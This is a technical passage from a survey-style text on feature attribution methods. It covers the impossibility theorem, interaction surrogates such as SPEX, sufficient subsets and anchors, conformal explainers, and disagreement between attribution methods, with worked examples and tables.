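The sum rule is also at the centre of the best-known negative result in the field, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim. The theorem covers methods that meet two conditions. One is the sum rule. The other, which the paper calls linearity, concerns models without interactions, which add up a separate function of each feature:

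f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_d(x_d)

For such a model, the score of feature i may depend only on gᵢ. SHAP in its common form and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. Together, the conditions leave no choice about the score. With a single reference input as the baseline, it must be

φᵢ = gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(x′ᵢ)

This number depends on the function at only two points, the input and the baseline. Suppose the input value is 2 and the baseline is 0. In model A, g(x) = x. In model B, g(x) = 3x up to x = 1 and 4 − x after that, so it rises to 3 and then falls. Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 2 at the input, so the feature scores 2 in both models. Lowering the feature slightly from 2 decreases the output of model A but increases the output of model B, so a reader can't tell from the score alone which way the output will move.

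The theorem turns this into a statement about every possible way of reading the scores. Take any rule that looks at the scores and answers "the output will fall" or "the output will rise". Let p be the probability that it answers correctly when the output falls, and q the probability that it answers correctly when the output rises, each for the model on which the rule does worst. Then

p + q ≤ 1

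Tossing a coin gives p = q = 0.5, which already reaches the limit. No rule can exceed it, because the two models produce identical scores and the rule must treat them alike. If it answers "fall" with probability p for model A, it does the same for model B, where that answer is wrong, so it can be right about model B at most 1 − p of the time.

The argument needs two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough that a model's behaviour close to the input doesn't determine its behaviour further away. Neural networks easily meet this requirement, but linear models don't, because their slope is the same everywhere and anyone can work it out from the score. Second, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of changes the user is asking about. If the user asks what happens when the feature goes all the way back to the baseline, the score gives the exact answer,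 which is that the output of both models drops by 2.

The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee that people can use such scores to answer questions about modest changes to an input, such as what a rejected applicant should change. The scores may still be informative for some trained models, since p and q are worst cases.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy the theorem's conditions, and those conditions make their scores unreliable for this purpose. Sarpong and Commey's short summary gives a different impression, describing the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions at once.

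The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, which doesn't obey the sum rule and gives the right answer for questions about small enough changes. It also doesn't cover the version of SHAP that averages over realistic values of the missing features. When two features are correlated, knowing one changes the expected contribution of the other, so a feature's score can depend on another feature's function, which breaks the linearity condition. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of deciding exactly what the user wants to know and then running the model on changed inputs. For the feature in models A and B, one extra run at a value of 1.9 would answer the question.

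The theorem gives little support to the idea that shorter explanations are more faithful. The problem in models A and B comes from measuring a feature's effect over a large change and then using the result to predict the effect of a small one. Shortening the list of features could not help, because both models need only one feature and contain no interactions. Dropping the sum rule would not be enough either, because leave-one-out also gives the feature a score of 2 in both models, even though it doesn't obey that rule in general.

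### How fit changes as an explanation gets more terms

Researchers have measured the effect of coverage more directly with surrogates, which are simple formulas that imitate a model on altered versions of one input, as in LIME. They can add terms to the formula and measure how much better it predicts the model's outputs.

*ContextCite* (2024) applied this idea to language models that answer questions from supplied documents. The features are the sentences in the documents, and the output is the probability that the model will produce the response it originally gave. *AttriBoT* (2024), which compares its own methods with it, describes a procedure much like LIME's: remove random sets of sentences, and fit a linear formula to the changes in the probability of the response. The fitting method, Lasso, chooses the weights w to minimise

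Σ (f(S) − f̂(S))² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

over the sampled sets S of remaining sentences, where f̂ is the formula's prediction. The second sum is a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero. A larger λ therefore means that fewer features get a score.

*ContextCite* found that a few runs of Llama-3-8B were enough to fit an accurate formula on news summaries and questions about encyclopedia articles, because each statement in a response usually depended on only a few sentences. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) adds that Lasso can work with fewer runs than there are sentences, for the same reason. Zeros in these explanations are often correct, so low coverage, meaning few non-zero scores, does little harm.

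A linear formula can't represent interactions, however many features it includes. Kang and colleagues therefore allow terms for groups of features:

f̂(S) = Σ F(T) · (−1)^|T ∩ S|

S is the set of features that remain in the input, and each T is a group with its own weight F(T). The sign of a group's term depends on whether an odd or even number of its members remain. They measure faithfulness by how well the formula predicts the model's output on thousands of randomly masked inputs:

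R² = 1 − Σ (f̂(S) − f(S))² / Σ (f(S) − f̄)²

where f̄ is the model's average output. A perfect formula has an R² of 1, and one that always predicts the average has an R² of 0.

For the small model f = 2a + bc, the best formula with a constant and a term for a has an R² of 0.84. Adding a term for b raises it to 0.89, and adding one for c raises it to 0.95, the highest possible with only single-feature terms. Adding a term for the pair b and c raises it to 1. Each of these terms improves the fit, even those for b and c, whose individual scores incorrectly predict the effect of removing either feature alone.

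Language models follow a similar pattern. *SPEX* handles inputs with about 1,000 features, and on long inputs it reproduced the models' outputs up to 20% better than single-feature methods. Only about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ percent of the possible terms in its formulas were non-zero. The percentage is this small mostly because every group of words has a possible term. A 350-word text has about 10¹⁰⁵ such groups, so even a formula with several hundred terms uses roughly that share.

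Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model got the answer wrong 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most harmful scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". *SPEX* found a harmful interaction between both occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar wording of the original puzzle.

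The method needed tens of thousands of model runs per input. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cut that number by about 90%. It uses the observation that when a group of features has a strong joint effect, its smaller subgroups usually do too. It first trains a set of decision trees to imitate the language model, then extracts the important groups from the trees. Across movie reviews, two question-answering datasets and captioned images, the resulting formulas fitted about 15% to 25% better than Lasso with single features. *ProxySPEX* also kept improving with more runs after Lasso had stopped.

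Butler and colleagues also varied the number of terms they kept. On movie reviews and captioned images, the fit improved as they added terms and levelled off at about 200. The reviews had 256 to 512 words, so 200 terms is fewer than one per word. An explanation with interactions can therefore have fewer entries than a full list of single-word scores and still predict the model better. Studies of circuits plot similar curves against the number of internal units.

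SHAP did surprisingly badly on this measure. *ProxySPEX* cites an earlier finding that SHAP's R² was below zero, which means its scores predicted the masked outputs worse than a constant would have. SHAP's scores account for the whole output, as the sum rule requires, but that is not evidence of a good fit. The rule applies only to the full input and the empty one, and it doesn't make the scores accurate for a random mask, which hides about half the words.

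*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* argues that single-feature formulas have more fundamental limits for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It proves that transformers can't represent linear or additive surrogates, so such a formula never matches a transformer exactly. The formula may still come close on variations of one input, as *ContextCite* found.

The main drawback of adding terms in these studies is that explanations become harder to read. Both papers on interactions warn that people find interactions harder to understand than single scores. Computing interactions can also fail. *SPEX* relies on only a few interactions being important, and in simulations the decision trees of *ProxySPEX* did poorly when large groups of features had joint effects but their subgroups had none.

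### Treating the conflict as a choice among several goals

Wang, Huang and colleagues show in *Multi-objective Feature Attribution Explanation For Explainable Machine Learning* that faithfulness, sensitivity and complexity conflict, so improving one can worsen another (low sensitivity is also called stability). Their method optimises all three together and returns a set of explanations with different trade-offs, rather than a single best one, so that people can choose according to their needs.

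A common measure of complexity, which Bhatt and colleagues proposed and Sun and colleagues also used, is the entropy of the scores:

complexity = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, with pᵢ = |φᵢ| / Σ |φⱼ|

By this measure, complexity is zero when one feature has all the credit and highest when all features have equal credit, so wider coverage usually means more complexity. If faithfulness conflicts with low complexity, then more faithful explanations tend to spread their scores over more features, which counts against the trade-off argument.

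The table applies this measure to three explanations of f = 2a + bc. Each error is the average squared difference between the drop in output that the scores predict and the actual drop. A missing score counts as zero.

| Explanation | Scores for a, b, c | Complexity | Error, removing one feature | Error, removing any set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a | 2, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Shapley values | 2, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
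| Leave-one-out | 2, 1, 1 | 1.04 | 0 | 0.29 |

If the goals are low complexity and a low error for removing one feature, all three explanations are reasonable choices, because improving on one goal means doing worse on the other. If the error covers removing any set of features, leave-one-out is no longer a reasonable choice, because Shapley values are both simpler and more accurate.

Existing methods, like leave-one-out in the second comparison, can be improved without a trade-off. Wang and colleagues compared their method with six others on eight datasets, and its explanations were more faithful, less sensitive and less complex. These three goals do conflict, but the older methods still had room to improve on all of them at once.

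## Explaining with a small set of sufficient features

An explanation can consist of a few features and the claim that they are enough for the prediction, instead of a score for every feature. For example, a lender could tell an applicant that a recent default was enough for a refusal, whatever the rest of the form contained. This kind of explanation is easier to test than a list of scores because anyone with access to the model can change the other features and see whether the prediction stays the same.

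### What counts as sufficient

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, give a strict definition for models that choose a class. A set S of features is sufficient for the input x if

f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for every possible input z

On the left, the features in S keep their values from x and all the others take theirs from z. The definition needs no baseline because it covers every value the other features could have. But a single odd combination of those values is enough to rule a set out, so the sets that pass can be too large to be informative. A looser definition lets the other features vary at random and requires the prediction to hold with at least a stated probability δ:

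Pr( f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S ) ≥ δ

The full list of features is always sufficient, so the useful sets are small ones. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller set inside it is sufficient, and it is a smallest set if no other sufficient set has fewer features. Suppose a model rejects loan applicants who have a recent default, or who have both a short credit history and heavy card use. For an applicant with all three problems, the default alone is a minimal set, and so is the short history together with the heavy card use, but only the default is a smallest set. A lender who gave only the default as the reason would be telling the truth, but an applicant who cleared it up would still be rejected.

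### Finding a minimal set

*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) uses a simpler version of the definition, in which the features outside the set are deleted or replaced with a baseline. One of its examples is a model that rates how positive a film review is. The model returns 0.9 if the review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0.

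The review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" gets a score of 0.9. Only three of its words can matter, so there are eight sets of words to check.

| Words kept | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| very | 0 |
| good | 0.6 |
| nice | 0.7 |
| nice, very | 0.7 |
| nice, good | 0.7 |
| very, good | 0.9 |
| nice, very, good | 0.9 |

Only the last two sets preserve the output, and the larger one contains the smaller, so "very" and "good" form the only minimal sufficient subset.

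A greedy search finds a sufficient set without the whole table. It starts with all the features, tries removing each one in turn, and leaves it out if the output stays the same. Removing "nice" changes nothing, so the search leaves it out. Removing "very" would then lower the output to 0.6, and removing "good" would lower it to 0, so both stay. The search needs only one check per feature, but it may miss the smallest set. In the loan example, a search that tried removing the default first would leave it out and end with the credit history and the card use.

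Deleting words is a weaker test of sufficiency than the strict definition. For example, a model outputs 0.7 for the review "The movie was good, it was actually nice". The word "nice" is sufficient when the other words are deleted, but not under the strict definition, because replacing two other neighbouring words with "very good" raises the output to 0.9.

Strict checks take a lot of computation for neural networks. A program has to prove that no values of the other features would change the class, and no known method can do this quickly in every case. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) reports that the greedy search needs one such proof per feature, while the number needed to find a smallest set can grow exponentially with the number of features.

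Under the probabilistic definition, keeping more features can make the prediction less certain. Suppose a model approves everyone except self-employed applicants without a guarantor. Half of applicants are self-employed, and half of each group have a guarantor. A random applicant has a 75% chance of approval, but a random self-employed applicant has only a 50% chance. A set of features can therefore fail even though a smaller set inside it passes, so a search that removes one feature at a time may stop too early. *Unifying Formal Explanations* reports that, for a single decision tree, finding even a minimal set is computationally hard under this definition but easy under the strict one.

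Researchers have tried to reduce the computation needed to find a sufficient set by simplifying the network. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) merges neurons that behave alike. The smaller network outputs a range that always contains the original network's output, so a set that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues instead use models that add up the outputs of separate small networks, one for each feature. For these models, a program can calculate how far each feature could push the total towards the other class, sort the features by that amount, and find how many of the top ones to keep. The number of checks after sorting grows only logarithmically with the number of features. The method requires a model with no interactions between features.

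### Anchors

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) turned the idea into a widely known method. An anchor is a rule whose conditions the input meets, and other inputs that meet them almost always get the same prediction. For the review "This movie is not bad", which a model classifies as positive, the anchor is that the text contains "not" and "bad". LIME, an earlier method by the same researchers, gives "not" a positive score here, so a reader might wrongly expect the word to favor a positive prediction in other reviews too. The anchor applies only to reviews that contain both words.

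Two numbers describe a rule A:

precision(A) = Pr( f(z) = f(x) | z meets A )

coverage(A) = Pr( z meets A )

Here z is a randomly altered copy of the input. For text, the method replaces words with others of the same part of speech. Precision measures how faithful the rule is, and coverage measures how many inputs it applies to. The method looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those with at least 95% precision, the threshold set in the paper.

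The search starts with an empty rule, which applies to everything, and creates candidate rules by adding each available condition separately. It runs the model on samples that meet each candidate rule, and takes more samples where it is hard to tell which candidates are best. It keeps the ten most precise candidates, adds another condition to each, and repeats. Among the rules that reach the threshold with high confidence, it returns the one with the highest coverage.

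Each added condition can only reduce coverage. *MAnchors* (2025) describes the search as moving gradually from general to specific rules, with precision rising along the way. Precision tends to rise because the search keeps the most precise candidates, but an extra condition can also lower it, as being self-employed did in the example above. *A Sea of Words* (2022), a study of anchors for text, reports that the standard software doesn't maximise coverage directly because calculating it can take a lot of computation. The software looks for the shortest rule instead, since shorter rules tend to have higher coverage.

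Ribeiro and colleagues tested how well the explanations predict a model's output on new cases, using three models on each of three datasets about income, re-arrest and loans. When an anchor applied, its prediction was right 93% to 99.7% of the time on average. LIME's formula, applied to every case, was right 66% to 81% of the time. But the average anchor applied to only 1% to 29% of cases. When the researchers used LIME only above a confidence threshold set to match the anchors' precision, it covered more cases than anchors in five of the nine comparisons. Combining anchors increases coverage. For one of the re-arrest models, a single anchor covered about 5% of cases, and ten well-chosen anchors covered about half.

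The researchers also asked 26 students to predict what models would do, and to answer only when very confident. After one explanation of the income model, students with LIME answered 89% of the questions and got 68% of those right. Students with an anchor answered 43% and got all of them right, taking less than half as long per question. But after a second explanation of the same model, accuracy was 90% with LIME and 87% with anchors.

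Anchors work worst for predictions that could easily have gone the other way. In one example, the model gave a man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000 a year, and the anchor needed nine of his 12 features. Such a rule applies to hardly anyone else, though it does show that the prediction is fragile. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be more useful in these cases.

### Where Shapley values and sufficient subsets differ

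Shapley values and minimal sufficient subsets can both be correct and still highlight different features. For a review containing "nice" and "very good", Camburu and colleagues calculate Shapley values of 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very". "Nice" scores about three times as high as "very", even though the minimal sufficient subset is "very" and "good". Shapley values average over versions of the review with words removed, and "nice" affects the prediction when "very" or "good" is missing. The minimal subset only includes the words that were enough for the prediction in the full review.

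The subset doesn't show how its features combine. In this example, "good" alone adds 0.6 and "very" alone adds nothing, but a model that added 0.45 for each word would have the same minimal subset.

Camburu and colleagues' other examples are models that rate beer reviews. The models detect words that name an aspect of the beer (taste, smell or appearance). They also detect words of praise or criticism, which have fixed values, and assign each one to the nearest aspect.

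One model adds up the ratings of all three aspects. For a beer with "an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste", it computes 1 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 1. The words "amazing" and "appearance" are enough for an output of 1, so the minimal subset omits the smell and the taste, although the model used both. The Shapley values include the smell and the taste, but "good" gets 0.40 and "bad" gets −0.23, so a reader can't tell that their ratings cancel exactly.

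Another model rates only the smell. It gives "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell" a −0.3 because "peculiar" scores −0.3. The subset "peculiar" and "smell" describes this rating well. But the Shapley value of "Tastes" is 0.26, twice the size of the −0.13 for "peculiar". This is because when "Tastes" is missing, the smell is the nearest aspect to "horrible", and the rating falls to −1. The Shapley values are accurate about the altered reviews, but the model didn't use the taste to rate the smell in the original review.

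Deleting words can produce misleading subsets in the same way. A model that rates only the taste has two minimal subsets for "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing." One correctly pairs "Tastes" with the first "amazing", but the other pairs it with the second, which counts towards the taste only because the words in between were deleted. The Shapley values are more informative here, with 0.42 for the first "amazing" and 0.08 for the second.

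An input can have several minimal sufficient subsets. In "Tastes good, refreshing", "Tastes" with either "good" or "refreshing" is enough for the rating of 0.6. "Good" and "refreshing" each get a Shapley value of 0.1, which doesn't show whether the rating requires one of them or both. A full list of minimal subsets would show this, but many methods return only one. A method called SIS returns several, but they can't share features, so it can't return both subsets here, which share "Tastes".

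Camburu and colleagues suggest giving readers both kinds of explanation, which would reveal the cancellation in the beer example. They built their models to produce these conflicts, so the examples don't show how often the conflicts occur in practice.

There is more than one way to count the features a decision depends on. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counts them by swapping values between an applicant and a typical reference person. In the paper's example, the reference person has a mortgage, a degree and a loan of $5,000 to $10,000, and the model rates them low risk. The applicant rents, left education after high school and wants a larger loan, and the model rates them high risk.

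One count, called SEV+, starts from the reference person and is 1, because giving that person the larger loan is enough to make the rating high. The other, SEV−, starts from the applicant and is 2, because reducing the loan makes the rating low only if the applicant also matches the reference person on housing or education. The larger loan is therefore enough for a refusal, but reducing it alone wouldn't reverse the refusal. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that these counts averaged less than about 3 for most models they trained on real data, so short explanations of this kind are often available even for models with many features.

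### Setting the size of the set by calibration

Any attribution method can supply a sufficient set if someone chooses how many of the top-scoring features to keep. In *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, Alkhatib and Lowry (2025) set this cut-off with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases to control how often a method makes errors.

Their method scores the pixels of k calibration images. For each image i, it finds the highest cut-off σᵢ at which the pixels scoring at least σᵢ are enough for the model to choose the same class. All the other pixels take a baseline value. The user picks an acceptable error rate ε, such as 5%, and the method chooses the highest σ among these cut-offs for which

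(number of calibration images with σᵢ ≥ σ, plus 1) / (k + 1) ≥ 1 − ε

At a 5% error rate, about 95% of the calibration images have a cut-off of σ or higher. For a new image, the explanation is every pixel that scores at least σ. A stricter error rate lowers σ, which enlarges the explanation. Selecting pixels individually produces scattered fragments, so another version keeps or drops whole patches of the image. It also rescales each image's scores so that one cut-off works for all images.

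Alkhatib and Lowry prove that the chance of leaving out a feature needed to preserve the prediction is at most ε, if the calibration images and the new image are independent draws from the same source. The guarantee is an average over images, so it doesn't hold for each image separately. The calibration uses only one baseline value for the excluded features, although the paper describes its feature sets as sufficient whatever values those features take.

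The proof also doesn't guarantee that the model will choose the same class from the explanation. If a new image's own cut-off is higher than σ, the explanation contains a sufficient set plus some extra pixels, which could change the prediction.

The table shows results at a target error rate of 5%, using scores from FastSHAP, a network trained to estimate Shapley values quickly. An error means the model predicted a different class when it was given only the explanation.

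| Dataset | Image kept (patches) | Errors (patches) | Image kept (pixels) | Errors (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals 10 | 27% | 5.9% | 30% | 13.1% |
| Cards | 57% | 3.4% | 91% | 6.4% |
| Dogs and Cats | 28% | 5.7% | 19% | 11.3% |
| Imagenette | 34% | 3.5% | 37% | 15.2% |
| Flowers 102 | 90% | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.9% |
| Oxford pets | 55% | 8.8% | 82% | 12.4% |

The errors exceeded 5% on four of the six datasets when using patches and on five when using single pixels. The 8.8% for pets comes from 2,733 test images, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The extra pixels may be part of the reason.

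The sets were also often large. An explanation that keeps 90% of a flower photograph gives the reader very little information. Set size depends heavily on the quality of the scores, and with KernelSHAP the patch version kept 93% to 96% of the image on every dataset. Users can get smaller sets by accepting more errors. On Imagenette, raising the target error rate from 1% to 15% cut the average set from 45% of the image to 20%, while the measured error rate rose from 1.1% to 9%.

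### Scoring groups of features

A sufficient subset reveals which features matter together but not how much they contribute. Scores for groups of features can supply both. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, motivate them with a result about how badly single-feature scores can fail. They add up the errors over every possible removal:

total deletion error = Σ over S of | v(N) − v(N without S) − Σ φᵢ for i in S |

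If a model multiplies d on/off features, like a longer version of the term bc in the earlier example, and all of them are on, then removing one or more lowers the output from 1 to 0. No set of scores can match the effect of every removal. Weiqiu You and colleagues computed the lowest total error that any scores could achieve for 2 to 20 features, and found that it nearly doubled with each extra feature. They conjecture that this exponential growth continues. An earlier version of their paper, *Sum-of-Parts Models*, presented the growth as a theorem, although its proof covered only up to 20 features.

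The number of possible removals also doubles with each extra feature, so the growth in total error is less alarming than it sounds. With two features, the lowest total error is 1 across four sets, or 0.25 per set. With 20 features, it is about 185,000 across roughly a million sets, or 0.18 per set. The result therefore doesn't show that a typical removal gets harder to predict as features are added. The paper also attributes the error to correlated features, but the cause in this example is an interaction, which would exist even if the features were unrelated in the data.

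Scoring groups of features removes the error completely. In the earlier model f = 2a + bc, the group {a} gets a score of 2 and the group {b, c} gets a score of 1, and removing any member of a group subtracts that group's score. The total subtracted then equals the drop in the model's output for every possible removal. You et al. prove that a polynomial never needs more groups than it has terms, but a complicated model can have an enormous number of terms, and nobody knows in advance which features belong together.

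Their answer is to build a new model around an existing one. A trained component picks up to 20 groups, each with 20% of the image's patches or the text's words. The original model makes a prediction from each group alone, with everything else blanked out. Another trained component gives each group a weight cᵢ, often zero, and the output is

f(x) = c₁y₁ + c₂y₂ + … + c_m y_m

where yᵢ is the original model's prediction from group i. The weights describe exactly how the group predictions combine into the final output. They don't explain why the trained components chose those groups and weights, or how the original model gets from the features in a group to its prediction.

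The explanation is also faithful only to the new model, which is less accurate than the original. On a set of ImageNet photographs, the error rate rose from 9.7% to 26.7%. Two earlier models with built-in explanations based on parts of the image, BagNet and FRESH, had error rates of 50.1% and 53.7%. On a reading comprehension task, the error rate rose from 31.8% to 36.6%. Accuracy on the photographs stopped improving at about five groups, so a reader wouldn't need to look at all 20.

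In a model like this, the component that picks the groups could classify the object itself and encode the answer in the groups' shapes. To check for this, You and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the class from the groups' outlines alone. Its accuracy was 0.1%, no better than chance, compared with 13.4% for groups from an older attribution method.

You and colleagues also worked with cosmologists on a model that uses maps of how matter is spread through the universe to predict the average density of matter and how unevenly it is distributed. The cosmologists wanted to know how much the predictions depend on voids, which are large regions with little matter, and on clusters, which are small, dense regions. In the paper's earlier version, clusters had more weight in predicting unevenness (14.8%) than density (8.8%), which was presented as a new finding. In the later version,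 they had less weight in predicting unevenness (28.5%) than density (34.0%). Both sets of weights can be faithful to the models they came from, so a faithful explanation of one trained model isn't enough to establish a fact about the universe.

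## When attribution methods disagree about the same prediction

A lender that runs two attribution methods on one loan denial may get two different lists of reasons. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, named this problem and measured how common it is. One data scientist they interviewed had seen two explanations of the same loan denial. Bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one and against it in the other. The data scientist called this a clear disagreement and would trust the prediction only if bankruptcy counted towards the denial.

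Both explanations could still have been correct. Suppose the applicant had never gone bankrupt. A bankruptcy would have made a denial more likely, so the slope for that feature is positive. But having no bankruptcy made a denial less likely than it is for the average applicant, so a score measured against the average is negative.

The disagreement problem arises when several attribution methods applied to the same model give conflicting explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) distinguishes this from conflicts between explanations of different models, which can arise even when the models make the same predictions.

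### Six measures of disagreement

Krishna and colleagues based their measures on interviews with 25 data scientists. Most of them, 21, relied most on which features ranked highest, usually the top five to ten. Nineteen cared about the signs of the scores, 18 about the order of the top features, and 16 about the order of particular features, such as salary and credit score. All but one thought that scores from different methods can't be compared directly, so the measures use only the order and signs of the scores.

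A small linear model is enough to try the measures out. It computes an applicant's credit risk as

risk = −5·income + 4·debt + 3·loan length − 2·account age + 1·inquiries

where each feature is the applicant's difference from the average applicant, in some convenient unit. The gradient gives each feature its weight as a score, and gradient times input multiplies that weight by the applicant's value. The numbers in brackets are ranks by absolute size.

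| Feature | Applicant's value | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −2 | −5 (1) | +10 (1) |
| Debt | 1 | +4 (2) | +4 (3) |
| Loan length | 0.5 | +3 (3) | +1.5 (5) |
| Account age | 1 | −2 (4) | −2 (4) |
| Recent inquiries | 5 | +1 (5) | +5 (2) |

Four of the measures compare the k highest-ranked features in each list, here with k = 3. The other two compare any set of features the user picks, here all five. One of these is Spearman's rank correlation,

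ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between feature i's two ranks and n is the number of features. It is 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top 3 that appears in both lists | 2/3 (income, debt) |
| Rank agreement | Share that appears in both at the same position | 1/3 (income) |
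| Sign agreement | Share that appears in both with the same sign | 1/3 (debt) |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's ρ | 0.3 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs in the same order | 6/10 |

Krishna and colleagues treat a disagreement as non-trivial if the rank correlation is below 0.5 or another measure is below 0.75. All six results fall below these limits, although neither list contains an error. The opposite signs for income are both correct, because a higher income would lower the risk and this applicant's low income raised it.

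### How often methods conflicted

In interviews with 25 data scientists at three US companies in technology and financial services, 22 said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreements between methods.

Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement among six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Two of their datasets were tables, COMPAS with seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants and German Credit with 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network and two kinds of tree-based model on each table. They also trained a recurrent neural network to sort news sentences by topic, and used ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, for photographs.

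For the COMPAS neural network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on several defendants, meaning that their rankings were partly reversed. Rank agreement also fell as k, the length of the lists, grew. Chance alone wouldn't cause this drop, because two random orders of seven features match at any given position one time in seven, however long the list is. The result fits the concern that an explanation covering more features contains more claims that can be wrong, although two lists can also differ without either being wrong.

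Feature agreement on COMPAS looked better, but the main comparison used the top five of only seven features. Two such lists must share at least three features, and random lists would have an average feature agreement of about 0.71.

Disagreement was sometimes stronger on German Credit, which has more features, and it was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. It was severe on the news sentences, where most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored the same large segments, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the features affects agreement, though the two pairs also used different methods.

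These rates come from a few companies and from models that were standard around 2022, so they don't show how often methods conflict today. More recent work has examined how a conflict can affect a practical conclusion. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three image networks to classify chest X-rays with similar accuracy. To see which network's heat maps changed least during the final stage of training, they took 2,430 X-rays that all three networks classified correctly before and after that stage. For each X-ray, they divided the area highlighted both times by the area highlighted at least once.

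| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ both build a heat map from a late layer of the network. LayerCAM weights each location by its own gradient, while Grad-CAM++ pools gradients over the whole image. A hospital looking for the model with the most stable explanations would choose InceptionV3 if it tested only LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 if it tested only Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 came last both times and only the top two models changed places, although the paper describes this as a complete reversal.

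### How people choose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues also ran an online study with 25 people, 12 of whom had taken part in the interviews. They showed each person five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS neural network, selecting pairs in which the two explanations disagreed strongly. Participants who noticed a disagreement could pick one of the explanations or answer that it depends. They chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0% of the time.

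About a third of the reasons participants gave for choosing an explanation concerned the method's theory or how recently its paper had appeared. In almost another third, participants said that one explanation fitted their intuition better, and in 23% they said that LIME and SHAP are the right tools for tabular data. None of these reasons shows which explanation describes the model, and choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations over faithful ones.

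Fourteen participants had run into disagreements in their own work. Half of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two proposed measuring how well each explanation fits the model. But measuring may not settle these disagreements. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* notes that users still don't know how to proceed because there are so many ways to measure faithfulness.

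### Telling apparent conflicts from real ones

Many conflicts are only apparent, because the methods measure different things. For example, they may explain different outputs. Most classifiers compute a raw score for each class and then convert these scores to probabilities. A feature that raises every class's raw score equally contributes to each score but does not change the probabilities.

Methods may also use different baselines. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which changing the Integrated Gradients baseline from zero to the average could reverse the sign of most features' attributions for the same model and input.

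Methods also differ in how they treat absent features. Suppose a model uses only x₁, and x₂ is an exact copy of it in the data. Shapley values assign all the credit to x₁ if the method fills in a missing x₁ independently of x₂, but split the credit equally if it infers x₁ from x₂. *GRANITE* (2026), which looks for regions of the input space where explanations agree, traces disagreement to this choice and to how methods handle feature interactions.

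Sarpong and Commey, in their survey of July 2026, propose a four-step check:

1. Make sure that both methods explain the same output and score the same kind of feature.
2. Compare their baselines and how they treat absent features.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by running it again with many more samples or steps.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the earlier steps find no difference.

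An example from the same survey shows how the check works. The model is f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), the input is x = 1 and the baseline is 0. The output rises steeply at first and is almost flat at x = 1, where it is 0.993. Gradient times input gives x a score of 0.034, and Integrated Gradients gives it 0.993.

The methods explain the same output and the same feature, so they pass step 1. Both use a baseline of zero, and there are no other features to fill in, so they pass step 2. For step 3, the gradient is exact here, but software approximates Integrated Gradients with a sum. If the software uses equal steps and takes the slope at the far end of each, the score is 0.87 with 20 steps and 0.985 with 300, so more computation widens the gap between the two methods.

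Read literally, the check classifies this disagreement as substantive. But the methods still differ in where they take the slope: gradient times input takes it only at the input, while Integrated Gradients takes it all along the path from the baseline to the input. Sarpong and Commey include the path and the choice of altered inputs in a more general principle about comparing methods, but not in the four steps. If step 2 included both, the check would correctly classify this conflict as apparent.

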